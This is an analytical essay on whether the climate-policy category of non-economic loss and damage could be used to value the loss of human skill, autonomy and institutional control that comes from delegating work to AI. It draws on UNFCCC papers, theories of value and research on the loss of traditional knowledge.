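# Non-economic loss and damage as a template for valuing lost human agency

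## Loss and damage in the climate treaties, and the question about AI

In the United Nations climate negotiations, loss and damage means the harm from climate change that remains after countries have cut their emissions and adapted to the warming they could not prevent. Some of that harm has a price, such as a ruined harvest or a season without tourists. Negotiators and economists use the term non-economic loss for harm that has no price because people do not ordinarily buy and sell what was lost, such as an ancestral home or a traditional way of herding reindeer. The UN climate process has published papers on non-economic loss since 2013 and now has a standing group of experts on it.

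The category of non-economic loss and damage may be of interest outside climate policy, since other slow changes also take from people things that have no market price. One such change may be delegation to artificial intelligence, in which people or institutions hand an AI system tasks or decisions they used to carry out themselves. People and public bodies that delegate for years may lose abilities and powers that don't appear in any accounts. Whether the climate category could cover such losses depends first on how it works.

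### What remains after mitigation and adaptation

The clearest account of the concept comes from three economists who prepared background material for the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which the negotiations take place. Fankhauser, Dietz and Gradwell (2014), in *Non-economic losses in the context of the UNFCCC work programme*, write the total cost of climate change as a sum:

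total cost = cost of mitigation + cost of adaptation + loss and damage

Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions to limit climate change, and adaptation means dealing with the consequences that can no longer be avoided. Loss and damage is the harm that remains after both, and it has an economic and a non-economic part.

The terms of the sum depend on one another. If countries spend more on mitigation, the sea rises less, so coastal towns need less protection and still suffer less flooding. Farmers who change their practices in time avoid some crop failures. The amount of loss and damage therefore depends on the physical change, on how vulnerable people are to it, and on what they did beforehand.

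Storms and droughts harmed people long before the climate began to change, so Fankhauser and colleagues compare two ranges of possible damage, each with its own probabilities. One is the range people would face without climate change, and the other is the range they face with it, after mitigation and adaptation. The difference is the loss and damage attributable to climate change. This calculation needs a baseline, meaning an earlier or hypothetical state against which to measure a loss. The baseline here is a hypothetical world without climate change, so it has to be modelled.

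The authors call the division into economic and non-economic loss somewhat arbitrary and admit that in practice the share of each is unknown. They also write that non-economic losses may well be the larger part in many developing countries. Since the shares are unknown, that claim has to be read as a considered judgment rather than a measurement.

### Slow-onset processes and extreme events

Climate change causes harm through both extreme events and slow-onset processes. An extreme event, such as a cyclone or a flood, has a date and a place, and officials can usually count at least some of its victims. Cyclone Evan, for example, displaced more than 7,000 people in Samoa in 2012. A slow-onset process builds up over years. In 2010, governments adopted a list of these processes: sea level rise, increasing temperatures, ocean acidification, glacial retreat, salinization (the build-up of salt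 in soil and water), land and forest degradation, loss of biodiversity and desertification.

The boundary between sudden and slow-onset events is not very firm. *Article 8 of the Paris Agreement*, a legal discussion of liability, lists drought among the sudden events, while Fankhauser and colleagues cite it as a slow-onset event that can make territory uninhabitable. Slow processes can also end abruptly, as when people put up with worsening conditions for years and then leave quickly once the stress passes a tipping point. Researchers find these tipping points very hard to identify because people move for many reasons at once.

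For the comparison with AI, the most important difference between sudden and slow losses is how confidently they can be traced to a cause. Fankhauser and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to attribute deaths to an extreme weather event, but far more uncertain to attribute slow or indirect effects. If harvests decline and malnutrition rises over a decade, prices, wars, and government policy will also have changed in that time, and any of them may have contributed. A slow loss can be as large as a sudden one and still leave much weaker evidence.

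### How the treaties came to include non-economic loss

UNFCCC's *Initial meeting of the Executive Committee of the Warsaw international mechanism* (2014) traces the negotiations back to Bali in December 2007, when governments agreed to consider "means to address loss and damage" in particularly vulnerable developing countries. Three years later, in Cancun, they set up a work programme on the subject. In Doha in December 2012, they asked for a technical paper on non-economic losses. The secretariat issued it in October 2013 as UNFCCC's *Non-economic losses in the context of the work programme* (2013), for which Fankhauser and colleagues had supplied the background.

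The following month, in Warsaw, governments created the Warsaw International Mechanism for Loss and Damage. It is less powerful than its name suggests. Its functions are to improve knowledge, strengthen coordination among the organisations concerned, and enhance action and support, including finance and technology. An Executive Committee guides the work and reports to the governments.

Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, reproduced in UNFCCC's *The Paris outcome on loss and damage*, is devoted to loss and damage. In it, governments recognise the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage, and they place the Mechanism under the authority of the Agreement's own governing body. The article lists areas for cooperation, with separate entries for slow-onset events, non-economic losses, and events that may involve irreversible and permanent loss. In the decision that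 accompanied the Agreement, governments added that Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation. The fund they later created for loss and damage is a separate institution.

The Executive Committee launched an expert group on non-economic losses in 2020, which became operational in 2021. The group's main product so far is an update of the 2013 paper, UNFCCC's *Non-Economic Losses* (2024), which concentrates on biodiversity and ecosystem services, territory and habitability, and cultural heritage. It draws on 22 case studies provided for the update and 38 that governments and organisations had submitted to an earlier committee. The group is now carrying out its second plan, which runs from October 2025 to October 2027. Governments also completed a review of the Mechanism at the climate conference in Belém in November 2025. Jinghann and Ramjee (2025) report in *3rd WIM review strengthens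 loss and damage pillar in the climate regime* that the outcome includes a global "State of L&D" report.

These institutions have given a class of losses a name, a place in a treaty and a group of people whose job is to think about it, but they have not produced anything like a running account of the losses themselves. The 2024 paper acknowledges that data and monitoring frameworks for losses of biodiversity and ecosystem services are "largely lacking", and living species are presumably easier to count than identities or traditions. Borrowing the category for another purpose would therefore probably bring recognition of the losses well before any measurement of them.

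### The eight types of loss

In their 2013 paper, Fankhauser and colleagues describe eight main types of non-economic loss, sort them by who or what bears the loss directly, and explain why each one matters.

| Bearer | Type of loss | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Life | People have a right to life |
| Individuals | Health | Well-being depends on it |
| Individuals | Human mobility | Displacement impairs security, dignity and agency |
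| Society | Territory | It provides sovereignty and a sense of place |
| Society | Cultural heritage | It contributes to social cohesion and identity |
| Society | Indigenous and local knowledge | It has spiritual, cultural and practical value |
| Environment | Biodiversity | It may have value in itself, and many ecosystem services rest on it |
| Environment | Ecosystem services | They include food, water, climate regulation and spiritual benefits |

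Although individual people ultimately suffer every loss to a society, Fankhauser and colleagues class some losses as social because the members of a society share the thing that is damaged. For example, no single Saami herder owns the tradition of reindeer herding, though a herder can own a reindeer.

An example of threatened territory is the Nile Delta, where projections of sea level rise imply that flooding or salt could affect 12 to 15 per cent of the agricultural land. An example for heritage is the ancient stone circles of Senegal and Gambia, a World Heritage site where drought causes the stone to crack. The example for knowledge is the Saami of northern Europe. Mild winters prevent reindeer from reaching the lichen they feed on, so the herds shrink and herding, which is central to the Saami way of life, becomes harder to continue. This can happen without a flood or storm. The paper's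 summary of what drives each type of loss lists only slow-onset events for knowledge, because the environment changes until what people know about it no longer applies.

Fankhauser and colleagues acknowledge that the list of eight was never meant to be complete, and it has already grown. When the secretariat announced the coming update in UNFCCC's *An update to the technical paper on non-economic losses*, it included societal and cultural identity as a further loss to society. The category is therefore open to new kinds of loss, though every loss added so far has been one caused by climate change.

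### The question about AI

Some of the losses described in the climate documents are surprisingly close to what people fear losing to AI. Fankhauser and colleagues treat agency as a non-economic item that displaced people lose, and define it as the ability to control one's location and livelihood. The 2024 UNFCCC paper lists skills related to local resources and livelihoods, and traditional forms of governance, among the losses that follow from the loss of cultural heritage. It adds that losing land disrupts people's feelings of control and their political self-determination. If these count as losses when sea-level rise causes them, one may reasonably ask why they should not count when AI, another slow process, causes them.

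That comparison needs a wider definition of agency than the one used for displaced people. Agency here means the capacity to shape one's future by one's own decisions and actions, and it covers skill, autonomy and institutional control. The examples that follow are invented.

*Skill* is what a person or profession can do without AI help. For example, a solicitor lets an AI system draft every lease for five years. When the system goes down, she finds she can no longer draft one she would trust.

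*Autonomy* is a person's ability to form and act on their own judgments and values. Suppose a man with two job offers asks a chatbot to rank them and accepts the one it ranks first. Doing this once isn't alarming, but if he makes most of his decisions this way, he may gradually stop working out what he wants from a job.

*Institutional control* is the ability of an organisation, or of the public, to understand, direct and reverse decisions made in its name. For example, a town council uses an AI system to rank families waiting for housing. When one family drops forty places, nobody at the council can explain why, and the council cannot return to the old procedure because the staff who knew it have retired.

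These losses can occur separately. The solicitor may have lost a skill while her values and judgment are still her own, and the council may lose control of its waiting list even though each of its employees is good at the work they still do.

None of them requires an incident either. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the council decides 1,000 housing applications a year by hand, and that each year it passes a further 100 of them to the AI system, which makes fewer mistakes than the staff did. After ten years the staff decide no applications. A register of incidents, meaning a list of dated failures, would show steady improvement over the decade, even though the council had lost the ability to decide applications itself. An event-based risk model, which multiplies the probability of defined incidents by their severity, would also miss this loss because there is no event to put into it.

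An outage might eventually expose the loss, much as a storm surge does more harm when sea levels are higher. Even then, the register would list only the outage, not the ten years of loss that made it serious.

But an empty register does not show that a hidden loss exists, either. It would also be empty if the staff had kept their skill by checking the system's rankings. To tell the two situations apart, someone would have to test the staff without the system at the start, as a baseline, and again later. Climate researchers also need a baseline when they compare the actual climate with one that never changed.

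The idea of a residue can carry over too, at least as an illustration. Delegating less would correspond to mitigation, regular practice without the system to adaptation, and whatever agency people lost in spite of both to loss and damage. The fit is imperfect because the sum that Fankhauser and colleagues set out contains only costs, whereas people delegate to AI because they gain something by it. An honest account would have to show the gain beside the loss. The comparison also requires a weaker claim than the thesis of gradual disempowerment, since a profession can lose a valuable skill while humans still firmly govern the world. According to that thesis, step-by-step replacement of human work by AI could permanently remove human influence over society.

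There appears to be no full proposal to use the climate category of non-economic loss to value lost human agency, although the search was limited and one may well exist. The UN documents provide no authority for this use, since their mandate covers only harm from climate change. Any pairing of a climate loss with a loss of human agency is therefore an illustration and has to be justified on its own merits.

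## What counts as a non-economic loss

Writers on climate policy use "non-economic" to mean at least three things: that people do not ordinarily trade something in markets, that nobody can put a reliable price on it, or that its value cannot be compared with money. Many standard examples fit all three descriptions, which makes it easy to argue for one and then rely on another. A burial ground that disappears under the sea, for example, has no market, no good estimate of its price, and perhaps no equivalent in money. A skill that someone uses at work fits the three descriptions much less neatly.

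### Untraded, hard to price and incomparable

Fankhauser and colleagues define the category by trade alone. To apply this test one only has to find out whether a market exists.

Losses can be priced without a market, though it is harder. If a flood carries away a free village footbridge, an economist can estimate much of the loss from the time and fuel that people spend on the detour. For deaths, economists derive a "value of a statistical life" from how much money people accept in return for taking small risks of dying. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that this calculation does not turn a life into an economic item. It assigns a money value for the purpose of assessment, but lives are still not traded in a market.

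Other writers define non-economic loss partly by how hard it is to price. Birkmann, Jamshed and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing climate-related non-economic loss and damage*, count a loss as non-economic if estimates of its economic value are imperfect or ethically problematic, or if market mechanisms cannot express it. Under that definition, the footbridge might stop counting as non-economic, and it might count again if the economist's data got worse. It seems odd for the nature of a loss to depend partly on the state of research methods.

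Incomparability is a much stronger claim. Fankhauser and colleagues call two items incomparable when nobody can express the value of one in terms of the value of the other. Their example is a decline in biodiversity, which may have no equivalent in years of good health. If values are incomparable, no one can add all the losses into a single number, and trade-offs between mitigation, adaptation and the remaining damage become hard to make. Fankhauser and colleagues say people disagree about whether incomparable values exist, and they do not try to settle the question.

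This restraint allows governments that disagree about whether a coral reef has a price to agree that nobody trades it. The drawback is that people who want to argue that a loss is beyond price can't use the UN definition as support. Serdeczny (2019) suggests in *Non-economic Loss and Damage and the Warsaw International Mechanism* that "non-market losses" might be a more adequate name for the category. The word "non-economic" came from medical malpractice law, and climate negotiators have kept it.

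### Welfare, well-being and rights

Whether a loss has a money equivalent depends on what one thinks makes things valuable. Fankhauser and colleagues describe three systems of value. In one, a welfare system, the aim is to maximise the satisfaction people get from everything they consume and experience. Items can often replace one another, so higher consumption can make up for a loss of biodiversity. Every item has a money equivalent in principle, even if it is hard to find.

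In a well-being system, an idea drawn from the economist Amartya Sen, a good life has several components and a person needs enough of each. Someone in very poor health, for example, is unlikely to benefit much from being rich. A rights-based system places firm limits on what anyone may do. People have a right to life and to freedom from hunger, and others must respect or support those rights even when that sets back other aims.

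Suppose a town uses an AI system to decide benefit claims, and no official can explain to a woman why the system rejected hers. The town offers her money instead of an explanation. In terms of welfare, some payment would leave her as well off as before. In terms of well-being, what matters is whether she still has enough control over her own affairs, and if she doesn't, more money won't give it to her. If she has a right to an explanation, the town still owes her one even if it pays her.

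The same contrast can be put in symbols, again as an illustration. Let M be the woman's money, C her control over her affairs, and W(M, C) how well her life goes. In a welfare system, for every loss of control c there is a payment m such that

W(M + m, C − c) = W(M, C)

In a well-being system, no payment m makes the two sides equal if C − c is below some minimum. In a rights-based system, the town first discards every option that violates her right, then compares W across the remaining options.

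Measurement cannot settle which of these systems is right, because they disagree about what to measure. Anyone who says lost autonomy cannot be compared with money is no longer using the welfare system and should say so. Even within that system, Fankhauser and colleagues see a reason to report different kinds of loss separately. Readers can then compare the losses themselves instead of relying on the comparison made by whoever adds them up.

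### Use, option, bequest and existence value

People can also value the same thing in several ways at once. The skill of building wooden boats by hand, for example, has *use value* because it produces boats. Use can also be indirect, as when trees help to keep people healthy by reducing air pollution. Fankhauser and colleagues define *option value* as the difference between the use value an item may have in the future and the use value it has now. A boatbuilder's skill would have option value if factories might one day be unable to supply boats.

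Some value does not depend on use. *Existence value* is the satisfaction of knowing that a thing exists, and *bequest value* is the satisfaction of knowing that future generations will have it. Someone who never goes to sea may be glad that people can still build a boat with hand tools, and even gladder that those people have apprentices.

The sum of all these values is called total economic value. The name is confusing because the sum includes things with no market, but it fits the method, since an analyst has to express each part in money to add them. Total economic value therefore assumes that the parts are comparable, so it cannot be evidence that they are.

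Existence value is the satisfaction people get from knowing that something exists, so an ecosystem nobody cared about would have an existence value of zero. Something with intrinsic value, by contrast, is valuable because of what it is. Many people would say that human autonomy has intrinsic value, and would consider its loss serious even in a population that had stopped caring about it. Calculations of total economic value cannot include intrinsic value.

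The different parts of the sum matter for delegation to AI because a system can replace some of them more easily than others. If an AI system drafts leases as well as a solicitor does, it may fully replace the present use value of her skill, and an analyst who looked only at present use would then find no loss. But the system does not replace the value of having someone who can draft a lease when it is down or teach trainees to draft one.

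### Context and the missing common unit

The items in the UN category differ widely, but Serdeczny identifies two features that non-economic values share. They depend heavily on context, and most are considered incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit of measurement.

To show that the value of what is lost depends on context, Serdeczny uses the case of the Marshall Islanders, who sought compensation for the loss of culture they suffered after the United States tested nuclear weapons there. The anthropologist Carucci told the tribunal that Americans move house six times in their lives on average and treat land as something to buy, use and pass on, while the Marshallese regard a family's land as part of who its members are. Measuring the area of land lost would miss most of this difference. Serdeczny therefore doubts that a fixed set of indicators can work, and proposes standard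 rules for assessing which losses deserve international attention.

The same is presumably true of skills. A market trader who prides himself on adding up bills in his head loses something when he can no longer do it, while an accountant who has always used a calculator may lose the same ability without caring.

Serdeczny takes her explanation of incommensurability from the philosopher Chang, who compares a child with a beach holiday. If one unit measured the value of both, our attitudes to losing them should differ only in degree, but they differ in kind, which suggests that no such unit exists. Yet a parent can easily rank the two, so things without a common unit can still be more or less important. In the same way, a council might judge that keeping staff who can run an election by hand matters more than a new car park, without being able to say how many pounds more.

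Asking someone to name a price for a good assumes that it has one, which is disputed for some goods. The philosopher O'Neill gives the example of friendship, which is valuable partly because nobody can buy it. Serdeczny does not reject economic valuation altogether for this reason, but she wants it to leave room for public deliberation about the questions it cannot answer.

Serdeczny's two marks, context-dependence and incommensurability, cover fewer losses than the UN definition. The footbridge has no market, but minutes and litres of fuel adequately measure most of its value. Context also affects the value of ordinary goods, since a coat is worth more in January than in July. The distinction therefore depends mostly on incommensurability, which Fankhauser and colleagues leave open. Serdeczny adds that people in different cultures disagree about which values are incommensurable, and that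 their views may change over time. A lost skill could thus be non-economic under the UN definition without showing either mark strongly.

### Whether to keep the division

Serdeczny later co-wrote *Economic and non-economic loss and damage* (van Schie, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), which argues that economic and non-economic losses overlap so much, and cause one another so often, that treating them separately can lead to harmful policy.

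Field studies have documented several kinds of non-economic loss. People who lost houses in Australia's Black Summer wildfires mentioned the financial cost but gave more weight to the loss of safety and memories. In Burkina Faso, herding families whose cattle died in a drought lost valuable assets. Many of the herdsmen also felt ashamed because they were no longer independent pastoralists, and the damage to their mental health made it harder for them to prepare for the next drought. In Fiji, planners moved a community without regard for what its homes and customary land meant to the residents, who were still deeply affected several years later.

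Losses also lead to further losses. After floods destroyed much of the rice crop in northern Bangladesh in 2022, families could no longer offer guests the hospitality that custom required, and some could not pay for their children's education. The missed schooling may reduce the household's income for years. After a landslide in Nepal, a non-economic loss led to an economic one, as untreated mental illness left people less able to work. Van Schie and colleagues conclude that researchers should study economic and non-economic losses together, follow the same people over months or years, and look for "loss and damage catalysts", meaning losses that trigger many others.

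The Scottish Government's *Climate loss and damage* makes a related objection. Technical experts with a Global North perspective developed most of the accepted ideas about non-economic loss, but affected communities rarely, if ever, divide climate impacts this way.

These are good reasons not to organise interviews or relief programmes around the division, but weaker reasons to abandon it. Fankhauser and colleagues sort losses rather than objects, so one field can suffer both kinds. They write that when salt ruins farmland, the lost crops are an economic loss and the lost knowledge of how to look after that land is a non-economic one. The argument from cascades also depends on the distinction, because saying that grief in Nepal reduced people's earnings requires telling grief and earnings apart.

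There is also a practical argument for a separate category. Van Schie and colleagues accept that researchers and officials have paid more attention to non-economic losses since the UN process named them. Without their own category, these losses may be lumped in with other impacts. Serdeczny gives the example of the economist William Nordhaus, who added 25 per cent to his estimate of monetised climate damage to reflect impacts he had not monetised, including extreme and catastrophic events. A reader cannot tell how much of that addition, if any, represents a lost language or homeland.

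The division between economic and non-economic losses seems most defensible as bookkeeping, a way to separate losses that already appear in the national accounts from those that do not. Even then, analysts have to watch for double counting. An analyst who values the mental illness in Nepal by the wages people lost, and also enters those wages as an economic loss, counts the same money twice.

### The baseline

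Deciding whether a change is a loss at all is as hard as deciding what makes a loss non-economic. Green and Meyer (2024), in *Harmless Loss*, distinguish loss from harm and argue for a broad conception of loss that covers many kinds of diminution, of any size. On their view, a person can lose something without being worse off. Even this undemanding conception requires a baseline against which to compare what the person has now.

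Philosophers of law face the same choice of baseline when they define harm. *What it means for an event to harm* sets out the counterfactual account, in which an event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off without it. In the causal account, the event must cause the person to be worse off, and one variant measures this against a historical baseline, which is how the person was before the event.

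The two baselines can give opposite answers about skills. Suppose three lawyers at a firm each draft ten leases without AI help, once before the firm adopts an AI system and again five years later, and an assessor counts how many are sound each time. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the assessor knows how many would have been sound after those five years if the firm had never adopted the system. The figures are invented.

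| Lawyer | Before | Five years later | Five years later, had there been no AI | Loss against the past | Loss against the world without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced solicitor | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Solicitor with failing eyesight | 9 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Trainee | 1 | 4 | 8 | None (gain of 3) | 4 |

The historical baseline exaggerates the effect of AI on the solicitor with failing eyesight, who would have declined anyway. It shows no loss for the trainee, because he is as good at drafting now as he has ever been, even though he has not learned most of what the firm would otherwise have taught him. His case is the most important of the three for predicting what a profession will be able to do in thirty years.

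Climate researchers use the counterfactual baseline, so applying the category faithfully to lost agency would mean using it too. But nobody can observe the world without AI. A firm could approximate this baseline by training some recruits without the AI system and comparing them with the others, though the groups might differ in other ways. The historical baseline requires only testing the same people twice, and it may be good enough for experienced staff.

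### Reversibility and substitutes

Fankhauser and colleagues treat "loss" and "damage" as near synonyms, while several later writers separate them. Puig (2022) describes two attempts to distinguish them, both from 2017. Lusk defines damage as reparable and loss as irreparable, while Page and Heyward ask whether people can still achieve their ends, even by different means. Birkmann and colleagues also associate damage with repair, and they arrange types of harm by severity and by how far they can be compensated. They class loss of identity as irreversible and social networks as partly recoverable with community support, especially for younger people, who make new connections more easily.

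Skill is hard to place on such a scale. A solicitor who has fallen out of practice can probably recover much of her drafting ability in a few months, so under Lusk's definition she has suffered damage. A profession in which nobody remembers how to draft would find the skill harder to recover, because no one is left to teach it. The time available also matters. A nurse who could relearn a manual procedure in six weeks cannot do so during a six-hour computer failure, so for the patients on her ward that day the loss is effectively permanent.

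Page and Heyward's question about ends is perhaps more revealing. If the solicitor's end is to give clients sound leases, the AI system is another means to it, and she has lost nothing as long as the system works. If her end is to understand leases and be able to write one herself, no system can achieve it for her. Two solicitors with identical test results could therefore differ in whether they have suffered a loss.

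*A science of loss* (Barnett and Tschakert, 2016) defines loss as what people suffer when they are deprived of things they value and for which there are no commensurable substitutes. Its examples include daily practices, such as gardening, and the occupational identities of farmers and fishers, so the definition could reasonably include the identity of a skilled professional. But if an AI system provides everything a person valued about a skill, losing that skill isn't a loss in this sense, however badly the person does when tested on it.

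### Who judges

Barnett and Tschakert think that the people who stand to lose something should help decide what counts as a loss. Values depend on experience and place, so researchers should work with the affected communities instead of merely studying them. Researchers should not claim to predict where and when losses will occur, but at a minimum they should identify which losses would be intolerable, for whom, and why. Barnett and Tschakert also caution that predicting a loss can help bring it about, because people who hear that a place has no future may stop investing in it. Skills could be lost in a similar way if students stop learning to translate because everyone tells them the profession has no future.

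*One thousand ways to experience loss* (Tschakert, Ellis and colleagues, 2019) is the largest attempt to apply this approach. It compares more than 100 published case studies from around the world and finds that the same climate threat could produce outcomes ranging from reversible damage to irreversible loss. According to a summary by Oceanbites, *One thousand ways to experience climate loss* (2019), there were 106 studies, and loss of identity came up in 58 per cent of those of high-income countries and in none of those of low-income countries.

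Poor people surely have identities to lose too. Researchers in poorer countries may have asked mainly about food, health and survival, or people there may have mentioned those first because they were more urgent. Either way, a count of reported losses partly reflects who asked the questions. A survey of AI and skill that covered only lawyers and doctors would have the same defect, and would probably find that people fear losing professional judgment.

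Lost skills are harder to assess than other losses. The solicitor knows best whether drafting matters to her, but she may be a poor judge of whether she can still do it, because she hasn't tried for years. A test can measure how much ability she has lost, though only she and the people who depend on her can explain what it was worth. The ability is gone even if she gave it up knowingly.

### Gross and net accounts

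Delegation usually brings benefits. A net account subtracts them from the losses, while a gross account records the losses in full and lists the benefits separately. The solicitor might be glad of the change under either method, but a net account could show no loss.

Climate accounting partly offsets harms with benefits. Fankhauser and colleagues define the loss attributable to climate change as a net change in risk, since a warmer climate may make some damage less likely. They note that people in higher northern latitudes should suffer less illness and death from cold. Subtracting deaths avoided from deaths caused gives a meaningful number, even though different people are affected.

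However, losses can't be subtracted from gains if the two have no common unit. Suppose a council's AI system saves it £200,000 a year but leaves no official able to explain the council's decisions. Calculating the net effect requires a price for the lost explanations, and anyone who denies that they have one can only report the saving and the loss side by side.

A moral argument supports doing so even when the units match. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, observes that standard models treat harms and benefits as symmetrical, yet preventing or relieving harm seems morally more important than providing a benefit of comparable size, and often more important than providing a larger one. If she is right, a large gain does not simply cancel a smaller harm, and readers need to see both figures to judge. The argument applies less clearly to losses that harm nobody, in Green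 and Meyer's sense.

Listing only losses can also mislead, because nearly every tool has made some ability rarer, and such a list would make the washing machine look harmful. The least misleading approach is probably to subtract losses from gains only when both involve the same kind of value and the same people, and otherwise to list them side by side.

### A skill that someone sells for wages

Losing a working skill can be at least partly a non-economic loss, even though Fankhauser and colleagues list lost wages among the economic losses. An employer buys work, but the ability to do it stays with the employee, who cannot detach it and sell it to someone else. In economists' terms, the labour market puts a price on the flow of work, not on the stock of human capital (people's knowledge, skill and health) that yields it.

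The usual way to value the stock is to work backwards from that price. In the lifetime-income method, which the economists Dale Jorgenson and Barbara Fraumeni developed in the 1980s, a person's human capital is the pay that the person can expect to earn from now on:

human capital = sum over future years t of (chance of surviving to year t × expected pay in year t) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^t

Expected pay allows for the chance of being out of work. Statisticians estimate it from what older people with the same education earn today, adjusted for expected growth in pay. The discount rate makes income in the distant future count for less than income now. The national figure is the sum of the results for everyone.

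45-year-old solicitors who earn £60,000 a year and have twenty years of work ahead of them would each be entered in the account at 20 × £60,000, or £1.2 million. For simplicity, this assumes that they all survive and that their pay grows at the discount rate, so the two cancel. If their firms used AI for all drafting ten years later, and the solicitors who were then 45 earned the same after inflation, each would still be entered at £1.2 million, even if they drafted only four sound leases out of ten without AI help, compared with nine for the earlier group.

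If AI makes the later group more productive and their pay rises to £66,000, the entry goes up to £1.32 million. The account then shows a 10 per cent gain in human capital, although unaided ability has fallen by more than half. If clients instead begin to draft their own leases with AI and solicitors' pay drops to £45,000, the entry falls to £900,000, even if the solicitors draft as well as before.

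The method correctly measures what people's work will earn, but it fails as a measure of unaided skill because the wage pays for what the solicitor and the system produce together. In the model that Fankhauser and colleagues use for climate damage, a smaller stock yields a smaller flow of services, so a fall in the flow can be evidence that the stock has shrunk. When people delegate to AI, the system maintains the flow while the stock of human skill shrinks, so the flow doesn't reveal the loss.

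Wages may not fully reflect the value of unaided skill. Some employers who worry about system failures would probably pay extra for staff who can manage without the system. But they would have to know which staff still have the ability, which they can't learn from work done with AI. They also have little reason to pay for protection when clients or patients bear much of the losses from a failure.

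Losing a skill that is sold for wages can be both an economic and a non-economic loss. If it reduces someone's pay, the lost pay is an economic loss. The skill also provides things that have no market of their own, such as the satisfaction of doing the work well, the capacity to teach it, and readiness for a failure. Some non-economic losses are harder to price than others. Readiness for a failure may be worth an ordinary sum of money that no account happens to include, but a craftsman's sense of who he is may have no equivalent in money.

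### Forgotten skills and skills needed in a failure

Office clerks once multiplied large numbers with tables of logarithms, which hardly anyone can do now. Because the ability has declined compared with the past, Green and Meyer's broad conception would presumably count this as a loss, though a harmless one. It is not a loss under Barnett and Tschakert's definition, because few people value the skill and a calculator, which is easy to replace, does everything they wanted from it.

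A ship's officer who can no longer find a position without satellite navigation has lost an ability of a different kind. On most days the receiver does the job better than she would. But if someone jams the signal, every receiver on board loses it, and probably those on nearby ships too, so a spare doesn't help and she has no substitute for the lost skill when she needs one.

Fankhauser and colleagues note that the value of an item can differ between possible states of the world, as it does with unaided navigation. Suppose a shipping company has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a serious signal failure in dangerous waters. A failure would cost it £10 million if its officers cannot navigate unaided and £2 million if they can. The skill is then worth 1/50 × £8 million, or £160,000 a year on average, even though nobody uses it in 49 years out of 50. The company should pay for regular practice if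 it costs less than that. The calculation involves no incomparable values, which suggests that better arithmetic could address much of the concern about lost skill without a new category. That changes if the failure would cause deaths, because people disagree about whether to include lives in the calculation.

The value of a skill also depends on how many other people still have it. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that a colony of animals is worth more if it is the last of its species than if it is one of many. Suppose a water company employs a hundred operators and needs ten who can run the plant by hand when the control system fails. The company is just as safe after ninety of them forget how, but if one more forgets, it can no longer run the plant during a failure. An analyst who valued each operator's loss of skill as it happened, by its effect on safety, would record zero for each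 of the first ninety. A yearly count of the operators who can still run the plant by hand would give the company more warning, without putting a price on the skill.

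## Human skill compared with traditional knowledge and culture

If a water company counted each year how many operators can still run a plant by hand, it would learn that the skill is disappearing, but not why. Researchers have studied for decades why Indigenous peoples and farming communities lose knowledge, and have compared what different generations know. Research on AI and skill is much younger, and its longest studies cover only a few years. The older research may therefore help predict how delegating work to AI could affect a profession, even though a tradition and a job skill can differ greatly in how much they matter.

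### How people lose traditional knowledge

Builders in Timbuktu traditionally used wood from local trees. Those trees are disappearing as the desert spreads, and the 2024 UNFCCC paper reports that residents have had to turn to imported concrete and steel. An apprentice who works only with concrete doesn't practice the older technique, and once the last builders who know it have died, nobody can teach it. First the surroundings that made the knowledge useful change, then adults stop using it, and finally the young don't learn it.

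The stages can also come in a different order. Maasai communities in Kenya hold three rites of passage that teach young men about their future role and pass on traditional knowledge. Families donate cattle for the rites, but drought has killed many of them and donations have fallen. The drought threatens the teaching even where the knowledge would still be useful. In Lamu, an old town on the Kenyan coast, people know from centuries of experience how the sea and the weather behave and which places are safe in a storm. As weather patterns change, that knowledge may become unreliable while people still remember it.

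Climate change is only one of many causes of the loss of traditional knowledge. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* lists formal education, the market economy, new technologies, modern health care and the shift to other languages among the causes worldwide. The researchers tested students on birds and on traditional uses of plants, and found that skill in an Indigenous language closely predicted how much a student knew. Most of the local names have no established translation, so students who lose the language also lose much of the knowledge. Male students knew more about birds than female students, probably because they were better hunters.

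Delegation to AI could interrupt learning in a similar way. Suppose a trainee solicitor learns to draft leases by having a senior colleague correct bad drafts. If an AI system writes the drafts instead, the trainee gets less practice and the colleague has fewer chances to teach. This case differs from Timbuktu because clients still need leases, whereas the trees may never grow back.

### Measuring the loss of knowledge

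Some of the clearest figures on the rate of loss come from the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. Reyes-García, Guèze and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of traditional knowledge loss among a contemporary indigenous society*, collected data from 1,151 Tsimane' on the uses of wild plants in 2000 and 2009. The net fall in the number of uses adults reported ranged from 9 per cent among women to 26 per cent among people living close to towns, or about 1 to 3 per cent a year. The researchers ran a simulation and concluded that chance could not explain the changes. A fall of 2 per cent a year would be hard to notice, but it would remove a third of the knowledge in twenty years.

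These figures count the uses people report, which may differ from what they can do. In *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill*, Kightley, Reyes-García and colleagues (2013) tested whether Tsimane' who know how to make an item are also good at making it, because confusion between knowledge and skill might explain some of the field's conflicting results. The same confusion is possible in research on AI, since a doctor who can describe a dangerous growth perfectly may still miss one on a screen.

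Researchers can also test old and young people at the same time, which is quicker than waiting nine years. The Vitality Index of Traditional Environmental Knowledge relies on this kind of comparison. Suppose people in their fifties score 80 out of 100 on a plant test and people in their twenties score 60. The young score three-quarters as high as their elders, a decline of about 1 per cent a year over the thirty years between the groups. But a single survey can't rule out that the young will catch up by the time they are fifty.

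*Wild edible plants traditionally collected and used in southern Yemen* reports two surveys that help with this problem. Around 1990, children and young people knew about as much about edible wild plants as their elders did. Nearly 25 years later, people over 60 still knew the plants well, but many of the young had forgotten names or confused one plant with another. Since young people had once known as much as the old, their age alone can't explain the gap. A survey of only experienced adults would have mostly missed this loss.

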